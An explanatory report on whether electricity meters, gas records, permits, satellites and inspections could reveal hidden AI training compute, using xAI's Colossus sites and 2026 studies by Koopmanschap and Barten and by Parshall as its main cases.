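xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, built its first Colossus data centre in a former factory in Memphis in 2024. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the time needed to bring the first cluster online as 122 days. The grid could not keep up. MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), a presentation by the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, lists 8 MW available immediately, 50 MW by 1 August and 150 MW from a new substation in 2025. The site's 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW.

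xAI made up the difference with gas-fuelled generators on its own side of the meter. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that they were still running while the utility arranged the new substation. The substation was working by May, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), but about half of the turbines stayed to power the site's second phase. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put the first data centre at around 300 MW that September. By then xAI was installing more turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply a second data centre just across the state line.

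In August 2026, the city utility was supplying less than 160 MW to both Memphis campuses, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceX says their combined computing power is about 1,000 MW.

| Period | Grid supply | Estimated load | Utility's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 8 MW | 130 MW | 6% |
| August 2024 to April 2025 | 50 MW | At least 130 MW | At most 38% |
| September 2025, first site | 150 MW | 300 MW | 50% |
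| August 2026, both sites | Under 160 MW | 1,000 MW | Under 16% |

These shares are rough, and most are probably too high, because the early supply figures are what the grid could deliver, not what xAI used. The utility's share rose between the second and third rows because the utility finished a substation. It then fell to less than a third of that level because xAI built a second data centre that ran mostly on gas.

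From May 2025 to August 2026, the grid supply grew by less than 10 MW while the computing load at least tripled. Someone with only the utility's bills would have missed one of the largest AI construction projects in the world. The roughly 840 MW that the utility did not supply could power enough H100s to perform about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP every 30 days.

On-site generation can also cause false alarms. In late November 2026, xAI connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*. Elon Musk said the link would provide almost 1,000 MW more, though Voltgrid News found that TVA had only approved a request for "more than 100 MW". If Musk is right, the metered supply could rise more than sixfold. A detector would flag the increase as a large new load, but some of it may replace power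 from on-site turbines.

To work out what a site really used, an investigator needs four figures:

site's use = metered supply + on-site generation − power sold to the grid − energy added to batteries

The utility meter directly measures only the power a site draws from the grid, although many meters also record power that flows back. This matters most for the physical model, which compares a site's electricity use with the chips its operator reports. If the site has generators, the meter reading is only a lower limit on its electricity use, and a bill that exactly matches the reported chips no longer rules out unreported ones.

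### Gas meters, air permits and other traces

Gas turbines need a lot of fuel, so a gas supplier's records can replace some of the missing electricity data. MLGW's *xAI FAQ* explains that xAI buys its gas from other companies, but the gas reaches the Memphis site through MLGW's main, and xAI can't exceed a contracted quantity. The gas record may be simpler than the electricity record, because an MLGW fact sheet (2024) lists four electric service agreements with xAI but only one for gas service, plus one for the use of its pipeline.

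Estimating a site's electricity use from its gas use adds some uncertainty, because small turbines turn roughly 30% to 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A 9,100 MWh run at the EU threshold would burn between 23,000 and 30,000 MWh of gas. This uncertainty is smaller than the uncertainty about how efficiently the chips work. A gas bill would therefore be almost as useful as an electricity bill for checking a declared run, as long as the site used little gas for anything else.

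Air permits are a less reliable record. In its notice of intent to sue xAI, the environmental law group Earthjustice counted at least 27 turbines in Southaven with a combined capacity of 495 MW. xAI had begun installing them in August 2025 without an air permit, because Mississippi had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without one. In a year, a developer could complete four 90-day training runs before the permit office had a file on the turbines.

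Even the number of turbines was hard to establish. Emails from regulators showed 59 without permits (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). Mississippi regulators counted 69 temporary turbines at the site by July 2026, more than double the number xAI had acknowledged (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). By then the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW. Voltgrid News reports that the state has since upheld a permit for 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,200 MW. Capacity is only an upper limit on generation, since operators keep spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance.

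The grid files were more informative than the bills. TVA's board must approve any load over 100 MW, and Memphis Flyer reported that the board approved 150 MW for xAI in November 2024. Fortune reported a second request for 150 MW two months later. Comparing these requests with the 50 MW then available could have shown that xAI expected to use far more power than it was getting.

Company filings can help too. Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines* found the turbine purchases in the documents SpaceX published to sell its shares. A company that stayed private would not have had to publish such a filing.

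Colossus could be found without these records. Gaffney describes a constant noise in the neighbouring streets, like a plane taking off. A 4.2 MW run would attract much less attention because it would need only one small turbine or a few gas engines, which some factories already have for heat and power.

### Why companies make their own power

AI data centres generate their own power mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. By that estimate, waiting a year for a 150 MW connection would cost at least $1.5 billion in revenue. This lost revenue would easily explain xAI's turbines, even if the company had no wish to avoid a meter.

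It is hard to say how common on-site generation at data centres had become by 2026. EIA's pilot surveys asked about it, but EIA does not seem to have published the answers. Colossus is probably an extreme case. Measured AI's newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that only one of the three Colossus data centres has a firm grid supply, but describes most leading AI capacity as still tied to a utility. Even xAI wants more grid power. Voltgrid News reports that SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for a planned site in Arizona.

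Government policy in the United States encourages on-site generation, mainly to protect other customers from higher bills. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies telling data centres to bring their own generation may make off-grid power normal, citing President Trump's plan for self-powered data centres. The Tennessee Valley Authority has also approved a special rate for data centres above 5 MW, which the Memphis Commercial Appeal described as a 10% increase. When the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the Southaven turbines, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the data centre's turbines would harm national security and progress in AI.

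Regulators could still measure the power under these policies. A government that encourages data centres to build generators could require a meter on each one, and the EU already asks data centres to report the whole site's consumption each year. But a utility wouldn't need to read the generator meters for billing, so somebody else would have to collect the data.

### Batteries between the chips and the grid

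A battery changes when the meter records a site's electricity use, but doesn't reduce how much electricity the site needs. The Greater Memphis Chamber reported that xAI had installed 150 MW of Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, by May 2025. Electrek counted 168 of them and reported that they smooth the supply from the grid and the site's own generators. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* put the number at 720 by July 2026, relying on a satellite image because xAI had disclosed few details.

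Smoothing a training run takes little energy. The site in the earlier example alternated between 100 MW and 60 MW every second. To keep the meter at 80 MW, a battery would supply 20 MW for one second and absorb 20 MW during the next. Each transfer is only 5.6 kWh, about a fifth of what an average American home uses in a day. The number of batteries needed depends on how quickly they can deliver that energy. If xAI's first 168 Megapacks provided the 150 MW, about 23 of them could supply 20 MW.

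Larger batteries can also smooth out longer events. If that site's load fell from 80 MW to 20 MW during a 30-second checkpoint, a battery with 0.5 MWh of spare capacity could absorb the difference. The same drop during a 20-minute fault would take 20 MWh. Electrek reports that xAI planned about 1,000 MWh of storage, which could remove both events from 15-minute readings if xAI used it that way.

Batteries can also make a running site look idle. xAI agreed to a demand response programme, under which large customers draw less from the grid when other demand is high. The Chamber says the batteries will help the site through these periods. The first site has as much battery power as grid power, so its metered load could in principle fall to zero for a few hours while the chips carried on training.

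Batteries would not change a monthly bill much. A 1,000 MWh battery could supply the 4.2 MW run for about ten days, but it would then have to recharge, and the metered total would rise slightly because batteries lose some energy each time they charge and discharge. On-site generation is therefore the main way to hide a run from monthly bills, while batteries mainly obscure the fast readings that could be used to distinguish training from inference. A meter between the battery and the servers would still record the original pattern, and the battery's control system would normally log how much power it had supplied.

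### From bitcoin to AI on the same connection

Former bitcoin mines attract AI companies because they already have large grid connections. In June 2024, Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner, agreed to convert several of its sites to host chips for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. The first contracts covered about 200 MW for 12 years. Core Scientific announced the deal, but its electricity bills would have been a poor way to discover it.

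A 100 MW mine, about the average size on EIA's list, has around 30,000 mining machines drawing 3.3 kW each. Suppose its owner replaces them with 77,000 H100s, which draw the same total power. The site still uses 72,000 MWh in a 30-day month under the same account and contract, but it could now complete a training run at the EU threshold in less than four days.

The conversion itself might show up in the meter data. AI chips need better cooling and faster networks than mining machines, so builders may have to close part of the site for months. If the owner closed a fifth of it for half the year, the monthly shares would be 0.074 during the work and 0.093 in the other months, both within the moderate fences from the earlier data-centre example. Converting the whole site at once would produce a much clearer drop.

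Interval data might hint that a bitcoin mine has been converted to AI. Many miners switch off when power is expensive, because they lose only the bitcoin they would have earned in those hours. Electricity is a much smaller part of the cost of running AI chips, so an AI site has more reason to keep going. If a former mine stopped responding to high prices, the utility might reasonably ask why. This would be weak evidence, because a miner on a fixed-price contract also has little reason to switch off.

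Chip sales would reveal far more than either. At $25,000 each, 77,000 H100s would cost more than $1.9 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. An order for 77,000 chips would probably leave a trace, but the 3,250 needed for a 90-day run at the threshold could easily be among the chips with no known owner.

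### One account, many users

In a shared data centre, the work can change when tenants move, without any tenant replacing its machines. Suppose thirty tenants use 2 MW each and the landlord pays one bill for 60 MW. Two of them leave, and an AI company takes their space and uses 4 MW. The bill stays the same, although the building now hosts almost enough computing for the 90-day run. Many landlords measure each large tenant's power to charge for it, so their records would show the change.

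Colossus now also has more than one user. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing on an agreement under which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at both sites. The agreement runs until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. The direct TVA customer is MZX Tech, an xAI affiliate. Anthropic's name is not on the bill, so an investigator who started from that account would have to go through MZX Tech and xAI to reach Anthropic.

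According to its filing, SpaceX also rents some of its AI computing from cloud companies and may use other firms' data centres. Some of Grok's computing could therefore use power billed to utility accounts with no obvious connection to xAI.

A single developer can also switch chips between training and inference. SpaceX says the same infrastructure supports both for Grok. Suppose a 100 MW site uses 80% of its chips to answer questions for 12 hours a day and 30% for the other 12, when fewer people are awake. The remaining chips train models. If both jobs draw the same power, the meter records a steady 100 MW, even though training takes up 45% of the site's capacity on average. Over 90 days, training would use about 97,000 MWh, enough for just over 10^26 FLOP on H100s.

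The training fills the nightly dip in demand, which makes this site look more ordinary. A single large run can't always gain and lose half its chips every day, so smaller jobs or the text generation used in reinforcement learning would fit this schedule better. Gas records, permits and chip sales would not help here, because the site's chips and power use are already known. The operator's scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips, would have the clearest record of the training.

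### Training across several sites

A developer may also spread one run over several data centres because no single one has enough power or chips. In 2025, Google reported that it had trained Gemini 2.5 across more than one data centre, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues regard Google as the leader in this kind of training. Large companies can link their sites with very fast private connections, which let the chips exchange updates almost as if they were in one place.

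Other methods need much less communication. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of iterations before the sites combine their changes. If they do this once every 500 iterations, they communicate 500 times less often. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold.

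In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on scattered computers. Reinforcement learning suits this setup because separate machines can generate answers with little communication. Projects like this show that distributed training works, but not that it is practical for the largest models. Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth training to let developers use smaller facilities and even consumer chips, which would make existing controls harder to maintain.

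Spreading a training run across several sites divides its electricity use among several utility accounts. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 42 MW on H100s. Split evenly across ten sites, that is 4.2 MW each, or 7% of the load of a 60 MW data centre. An investigator would have to know which ten accounts to add together, and the sites might be in different countries.

Cloud companies' invoices record the use of rented chips much better than electricity meters do. A training run at the EU threshold needs about 7 million H100 chip-hours, and the provider has to count those hours to charge for them. The invoice also identifies the customer who rented the chips, which an electricity bill does not.

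Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, studied compute structuring, in which developers split or alter their work to avoid regulation. The term comes from banking, where "structuring" means breaking up cash deposits to keep each one below the amount a bank must report. Seferis and Fist considered the forms structuring could take in AI, derived a detection method from what cloud providers could realistically observe, and tested it against a range of scenarios. They concluded that detection is "probably both feasible and practical".

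This result is more encouraging than anything in the electricity data, because cloud providers can connect separate jobs to one customer. But it depends on assumptions about the providers' capabilities, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that future changes in AI workloads could invalidate their method. If a developer uses several providers, each one sees only its own part of the work, so a regulator would need to combine their records, including those of foreign companies.

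The method also works only if a provider is willing to check how many chip-hours a developer uses. A developer that trains on its own chips has no outside company counting them. xAI, for example, owns both Colossus sites. The closest equivalent is the chip maker's sales record, which can show how much computing power the developer bought but not how the developer used it.

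## Proposals and studies on finding hidden data centres through the grid

A developer that buys its own chips and avoids cloud companies still has to put the chips in a building, and that building usually gets its power from the grid. Since 2024, several researchers have proposed using electricity data to find such buildings. Most of them are writing about a possible treaty that limits AI training and lets countries check on one another, which would be far stricter than any AI law in force in 2026. Two studies published in 2026 estimate the smallest data centre such a search could find, with rather different results.

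### Power monitoring in treaty proposals

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed energy monitoring as one way for countries to verify an AI agreement. They reasoned that companies were spending huge sums on power for data centres, so a secret one might be detectable from its power supply. The idea has become fairly standard. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight sets of proposals, of which five include monitoring power consumption and six include satellites.

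Scher and Thiergart doubted that power use would reveal a training run split between many sites. In their example, a government splits a run that needs 100,000 H100s between 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a government that wanted to cheat could afford it. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they thought was probably too little to reveal the site. A government could also generate the power itself, for example with naval reactors. The US Navy has at least 100 of these, each producing tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

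Their second objection was that a search for data centres would mostly find the wrong ones, because over 80% of data centres' power in 2024 went to work other than AI. They allowed that such a search might be enough for domestic regulation, where the opponent is a company rather than a state.

A year later, Scher helped to write a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and moves nearly all AI chips into monitored buildings.

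An appendix to the treaty suggests eleven methods for finding the chips, including power monitoring, in which inspectors visit any site that uses an unusual amount of power. Scher and colleagues expect this to be straightforward, and suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned it into a data centre. The example is a little odd, because a converted smelter could use exactly as much electricity as a working one, so inspectors would be visiting it because of its size rather than any unusual power use.

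The appendix rates each method by the size of cluster it could find. It rates power monitoring as very useful for countries checking on one another at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and gives it no rating at 1,000 or below. It rates power monitoring as only somewhat useful for a government searching its own territory, even at the largest sizes, perhaps because that government can also demand sales records and compulsory reports. Foreign inspectors have fewer sources of information, and Scher and colleagues point out that governments would share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. A cheating government could falsify the data, but hiding the transmission lines from satellites would be harder.

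### The thresholds a treaty would enforce

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. It also requires every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared building. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s, computing with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten collected thresholds from three other proposals published in 2025: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The last column of the table shows each cluster threshold converted to power, at 1.3 kW per H100.

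| Proposal | Bans training above | Oversees training above | Oversees clusters above | Power of that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | 0.02 MW |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second, or 100 H100s | 0.13 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second, or 1,000 H100s | 1.3 MW |
| "Pause button" plan | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |

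All three cluster thresholds are well below the 10,000 chips at which the draft treaty expects power monitoring to work. The treaty's own limit of 16 chips is over 600 times smaller. Under the treaty, the coalition would therefore search in stages, registering clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. Registering the rest would take two years and rely on other methods, such as whistleblowers and watching the black market in chips.

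### How many other customers look the same

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a cluster must be before each enforcement method stops working. They considered three cluster sizes, assuming 1 kW per H100.

A cluster of 10,000 chips draws 10 MW around the clock, and a utility can see a load that large. But 335 to 1,325 known data centres are also that size, and bitcoin mines, smelters, paper mills, chip factories, and large hospital and university campuses have similar loads. The load alone therefore shows little more than that a large electricity user is running.

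A cluster of 1,000 chips drawing 1 MW must also be distinguished from ordinary hospitals, hotels and cold stores. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a 100-chip cluster, which draws 100 kW, as one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States, with power use that doesn't set it apart.

"Millions" seems too high. Parshall's study of the American grid cites a federal survey that counts 5.9 million commercial buildings, of which only about 943,000 draw more than 25 kW on average. The number that average 100 kW must be smaller still.

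| Average load | Data centres worldwide, from *How to Catch a GPU* | American commercial buildings above that load, from Parshall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Very few (the largest in the survey averaged 13 MW) |
| 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Fewer than 943,000 |
| 0.025 MW | No estimate | 943,000 |

The survey dates from 2018, before most of the AI building boom, and it leaves out factories. Still, it suggests that a 1 MW cluster in the United States would be one of thousands of customers, few enough for an authority to check individually.

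### What satellites add

One big advantage of satellites over meters is that a foreign government can use them without asking permission. Satellite images can reveal a data centre mainly through its cooling equipment, because a small building with many cooling towers is suspicious. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

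This clue disappears quickly as the data centre shrinks. At 1 MW, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container, cooled by the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43% of commercial buildings.

The best evidence for a cut-off near 10 MW comes from an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often it mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters a lot when scanning a whole country. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

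Public sources are also incomplete. Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images for data centres, but those it located contain only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. A more thorough search would find more, because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using meters and satellites together, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power. If the two methods are independent and each wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, both would flag only 0.25% of them. Independence is doubtful for a cluster inside a steel mill, though, because the mill's huge electrical load and large cooling equipment would help hide the cluster from both methods.

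Koopmanschap and Barten say that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if someone is deliberately hiding them, and that on-site generation would defeat power monitoring for clusters of any size. Their analysis leaves out legal barriers. They add that if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, the search for hidden chips would be needed only once, when the treaty began.

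### Fifty false alarms for two hidden clusters

Suppose a country has 1,000 accounts large enough to hide a big cluster, and two of them do. The detector catches 80% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 5% of innocent accounts. On average, that gives

2 × 0.80 = 1.6 true flags

998 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false flags

Only about 3% of the flags are right, but if inspectors visit all 52 or so flagged sites, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the two clusters, assuming that the detector's misses are independent. If they visited 52 of the 1,000 sites at random, the chance would be 10%.

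Fifty wasted inspections also seem affordable. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $500,000, which Scher and colleagues give as the price of 16 H100s in 2025. The visits can be short because a large data centre is immediately recognisable from inside. There are larger precedents for such inspections. The United States and Russia carried out hundreds in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. An innocent factory would lose a morning, and a letter beforehand might make some visits unnecessary.

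The second round of inspections should take less work than the first. A cold store that the detector flags because it runs day and night will show the same pattern of electricity use next year, and inspectors will already know why. They would still have to return occasionally, since the owner could install chips after the visit.

This reasoning applies only to hidden facilities. In a known data centre, finding AI chips would prove nothing.

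The 80% and 5% are invented, but Parshall tested a very simple detector that did about as well. It flags a meter if monthly consumption rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. Of 804 real meters with nothing added, it flagged 17, or 2%. Parshall then added the load of a small AI cluster to each meter's record. The detector missed 17% to 26% of the clusters among customers whose own load was one to five times the cluster's, with the results weighted to match American accounts. Most of the meters were on campuses and only six were industrial, so nobody knows whether the detector would do as well on 1,000 very large customers.

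The same calculation gives much worse results for small clusters. About 1.22 million American accounts average at least as much power as 16 H100s with their cooling. If two of these accounts hide a cluster, the detector still produces 1.6 true flags on average, but it also produces 61,000 false ones. Checking them all at $10,000 per visit would cost $610 million, and the two clusters together could barely reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. To get back to 50 false flags, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.004% of innocent accounts.

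Parshall is more optimistic because a developer who wants to train a large model on such small clusters needs many more than two.

### Sixteen chips on their own meter

Parshall's study, published in November 2026, is the most direct attempt to work out whether the grid could reveal hidden AI training. It assumes something like the draft treaty, with inspectors who can trust the meter data. A rich private group tries to evade them by training one model across many small sites that exchange updates only occasionally. The study leaves out off-grid power and data centres the authorities already know about.

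The smallest cluster it considers has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kW, including cooling. That is as much as 20 homes use, so Parshall rules out ordinary houses. If the developer rents a small commercial building for the cluster, the flat load should stand out, because only 6 of the 796 buildings mentioned earlier had loads as steady. About 492,000 American commercial buildings average at least 50 kW, according to a federal model that Parshall also uses. If the same share of them had loads that flat, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit.

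That would be a very manageable number, but it is based on those six buildings. Most of the sample came from universities and public buildings, and including cold stores and telephone exchanges would probably raise the share. Parshall also tried a looser test that counted buildings whose electricity use was flat in at least one month of the year, and 4% passed, which would mean about 20,000 visits. The sample also includes only buildings above 50 kW, so it leaves out loads the size of a 16-chip cluster on its own meter, which averages 26 kW.

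### Clusters behind a larger customer's meter

A careful developer would put the chips in someone else's building, where the owner's electricity use masks theirs. Parshall accepts that meter data can't directly reveal such a cluster if it uses less than a fifth of the owner's load. The data can still rule out buildings that use too little electricity to hide one. About 235,000 American sites use enough to hide 16 H100s, around 21,000 could hide 128, and roughly 700 could hide 2,048. Annual electricity bills are enough to identify these sites.

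Inspectors then visit sites from the list at random. They don't need to find every cluster, because finding one exposes the run. If N sites could be hosts, S of them really are, and each visit to a real host finds the chips with probability d, the number of visits needed for a probability g of finding at least one cluster is

visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 16-chip clusters would need 131 sites to finish in two years. If inspectors never miss anything, the formula gives about 5,300 visits for a 95% chance of success, or 2,650 a year. The table shows Parshall's results for other cases.

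| Training run | On 16-chip clusters | On 128-chip clusters | On 2,048-chip clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 sites, 24,112 visits a year | 2 sites, 8,239 visits | 1 site, 329 visits |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 sites, 2,649 visits | 18 sites, 1,627 visits | 1 site, 329 visits |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 sites, 267 visits | 174 sites, 181 visits | 12 sites, 77 visits |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, which gives inspectors more chances to find one. Every case in the table involves fewer inspections than the about 30,000 that OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out each year.

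Training faster doesn't help the developer much. To finish the 10^25 run in 90 days instead of two years, it would need about 107 small sites instead of 13. Inspectors would have to make around 6,500 visits in those 90 days, which is close to the yearly rate needed for the two-year run.

The table assumes that the inspectors know the size of the clusters. If they don't, they have to cover every size, and the number of visits needed each year rises to about 40,000 for 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold), 6,700 for 10^26 and 800 for 10^27. The first figure is a third more than the number of inspections OSHA carries out in a year.

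Two other assumptions favour the inspectors. The first is that they can ignore any customer whose load is less than five times the cluster's, because a detector would have caught a cluster there. Parshall's simple detector misses about a fifth of such clusters, and putting the missed customers back on the list roughly doubles the visits. The second is that a visit to the right building always succeeds. An owner with an hour's warning might switch the chips off or pass them off as ordinary servers. If half the visits fail, the number doubles again for a run with many sites. Together, these changes raise the 2,650 visits for the 10^26 run to about 10,000, and the 24,000 for the 10^25 run to over 90,000. A run on a single site would take about ten times as many visits as the table shows. Repeat visits won't help if a cluster is so well hidden that inspectors always miss it.

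The people involved in a hidden run may be a bigger problem for the developer than inspectors. A run on 131 sites needs 131 willing hosts, as well as electricians and technicians. If each host had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 93%. The developer could avoid this by using one large site, but it would then have only about 700 places to choose from.

How high the chance of being caught needs to be depends on what the developer stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, under which a rational developer cheats only if

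chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter a developer. A 95% chance is enough unless the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. A developer who expects to build the world's most powerful AI might well believe the gain is that large.

### Looking for small clusters from further up the grid

Parshall also tested whether faster measurements could pick out a small cluster without a visit. Nobody had recordings of a hidden cluster, so Parshall added the logged power of real training jobs to recordings from the Caltech campus and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. One job fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 H100s and produced a pulse about every ten seconds, but none of the jobs pre-trained a language model.

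The result depends heavily on the wiring. Commercial buildings usually receive power on three wires, called phases. If all the chips are on one phase, they create an imbalance with the other two that is much easier to see than a change in the total. An electrician can remove this imbalance by spreading the chips evenly across all three phases.

| Where the meter is | Training pulse, chips on one phase | Training pulse, chips spread over three | Moment the chips switch on, however wired |
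|---|---|---|---|
| One building, about 250 kW | Found every hour | Found for some jobs in some seasons | Found 98–100% of the time |
| Part of a campus, about 1.2 MW | Found every hour | Mostly lost | Found 18–24% of the time in two seasons, not at all in winter |
| Whole campus, about 5.5 MW | Found every hour with the better of two settings | No better than false alarms | No better than false alarms |

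Doubling the cluster to 32 chips raised the detection rate for switching on to 91–99% at the 1.2 MW meter in the same two seasons. The cluster still could not be detected in the whole campus's total load. The meters were precise enough, but lifts, pumps and air conditioners also switch on and off, and at Caltech the ordinary daytime jumps in load they caused were larger than the cluster's 26 kW.

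This method raises too many false alarms to search a whole country. Parshall set the pulse detector to raise about one false alarm a day at each meter, but a few tests produced 7 to 13 times as many because the background had changed since the detector learned it. When the threshold was set with a standard formula, the detector should have raised about one false alarm in 1,000 hours, but it raised them in at least 30% of hours. The United States has around 200,000 feeders, so one false alarm a day on each would add up to six million a month. Getting that down to one a month nationwide would require a false alarm rate about seven orders of magnitude lower.

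The detector could be more useful as a second step, to monitor a building that investigators already suspect. It worked well on individual buildings, and one false alarm a day is tolerable when there is only one building to watch.

Parshall says AI produced the appendices, which contain nearly all of these detection rates. The inspection formula reproduces the numbers in the main text, but the tests on campus recordings would be worth repeating independently.

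### Where the two 2026 studies disagree

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as clusters shrink, and that detection gets sharply worse below 10,000 H100-equivalents. Parshall concludes that the grid can often reveal clusters of 25 kW and up, about 400 times smaller than that threshold. They disagree partly about what counts as success. Koopmanschap and Barten require that no cluster above the threshold remain unknown, while Parshall needs to find only one site belonging to a run.

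They also assume different opponents. Parshall assumes that inspectors have trustworthy readings from American meters and can enter American buildings. In an international agreement, the government being checked may control both the utility and access to the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the need for the utility's cooperation as a serious limit on power monitoring, and it is hard to see how Parshall's method would work without that cooperation.

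Parshall's argument is stronger for a cluster on its own meter in a cooperative country. Koopmanschap and Barten compare a small cluster with all customers who use as much power, but few of them use it as steadily. A 1 MW cluster in a building labelled as an office should be quite easy to pick out.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest about small clusters inside busy factories, because neither has a way to detect one in ordinary meter data. Parshall proposes visiting factories at random, using electricity records only to narrow the list from millions of buildings to 235,000. The records make the search much smaller, but the method still relies mainly on inspections.

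More efficient chips will make both problems harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt multiplies by about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster built in 2031 would need only about 1 MW to match the speed of a 10 MW cluster from 2026. Satellites can recognise a 10 MW cluster, but a 1 MW cluster draws only about as much power as a hospital. The draft treaty would ban research into more efficient AI chips, partly for this reason.
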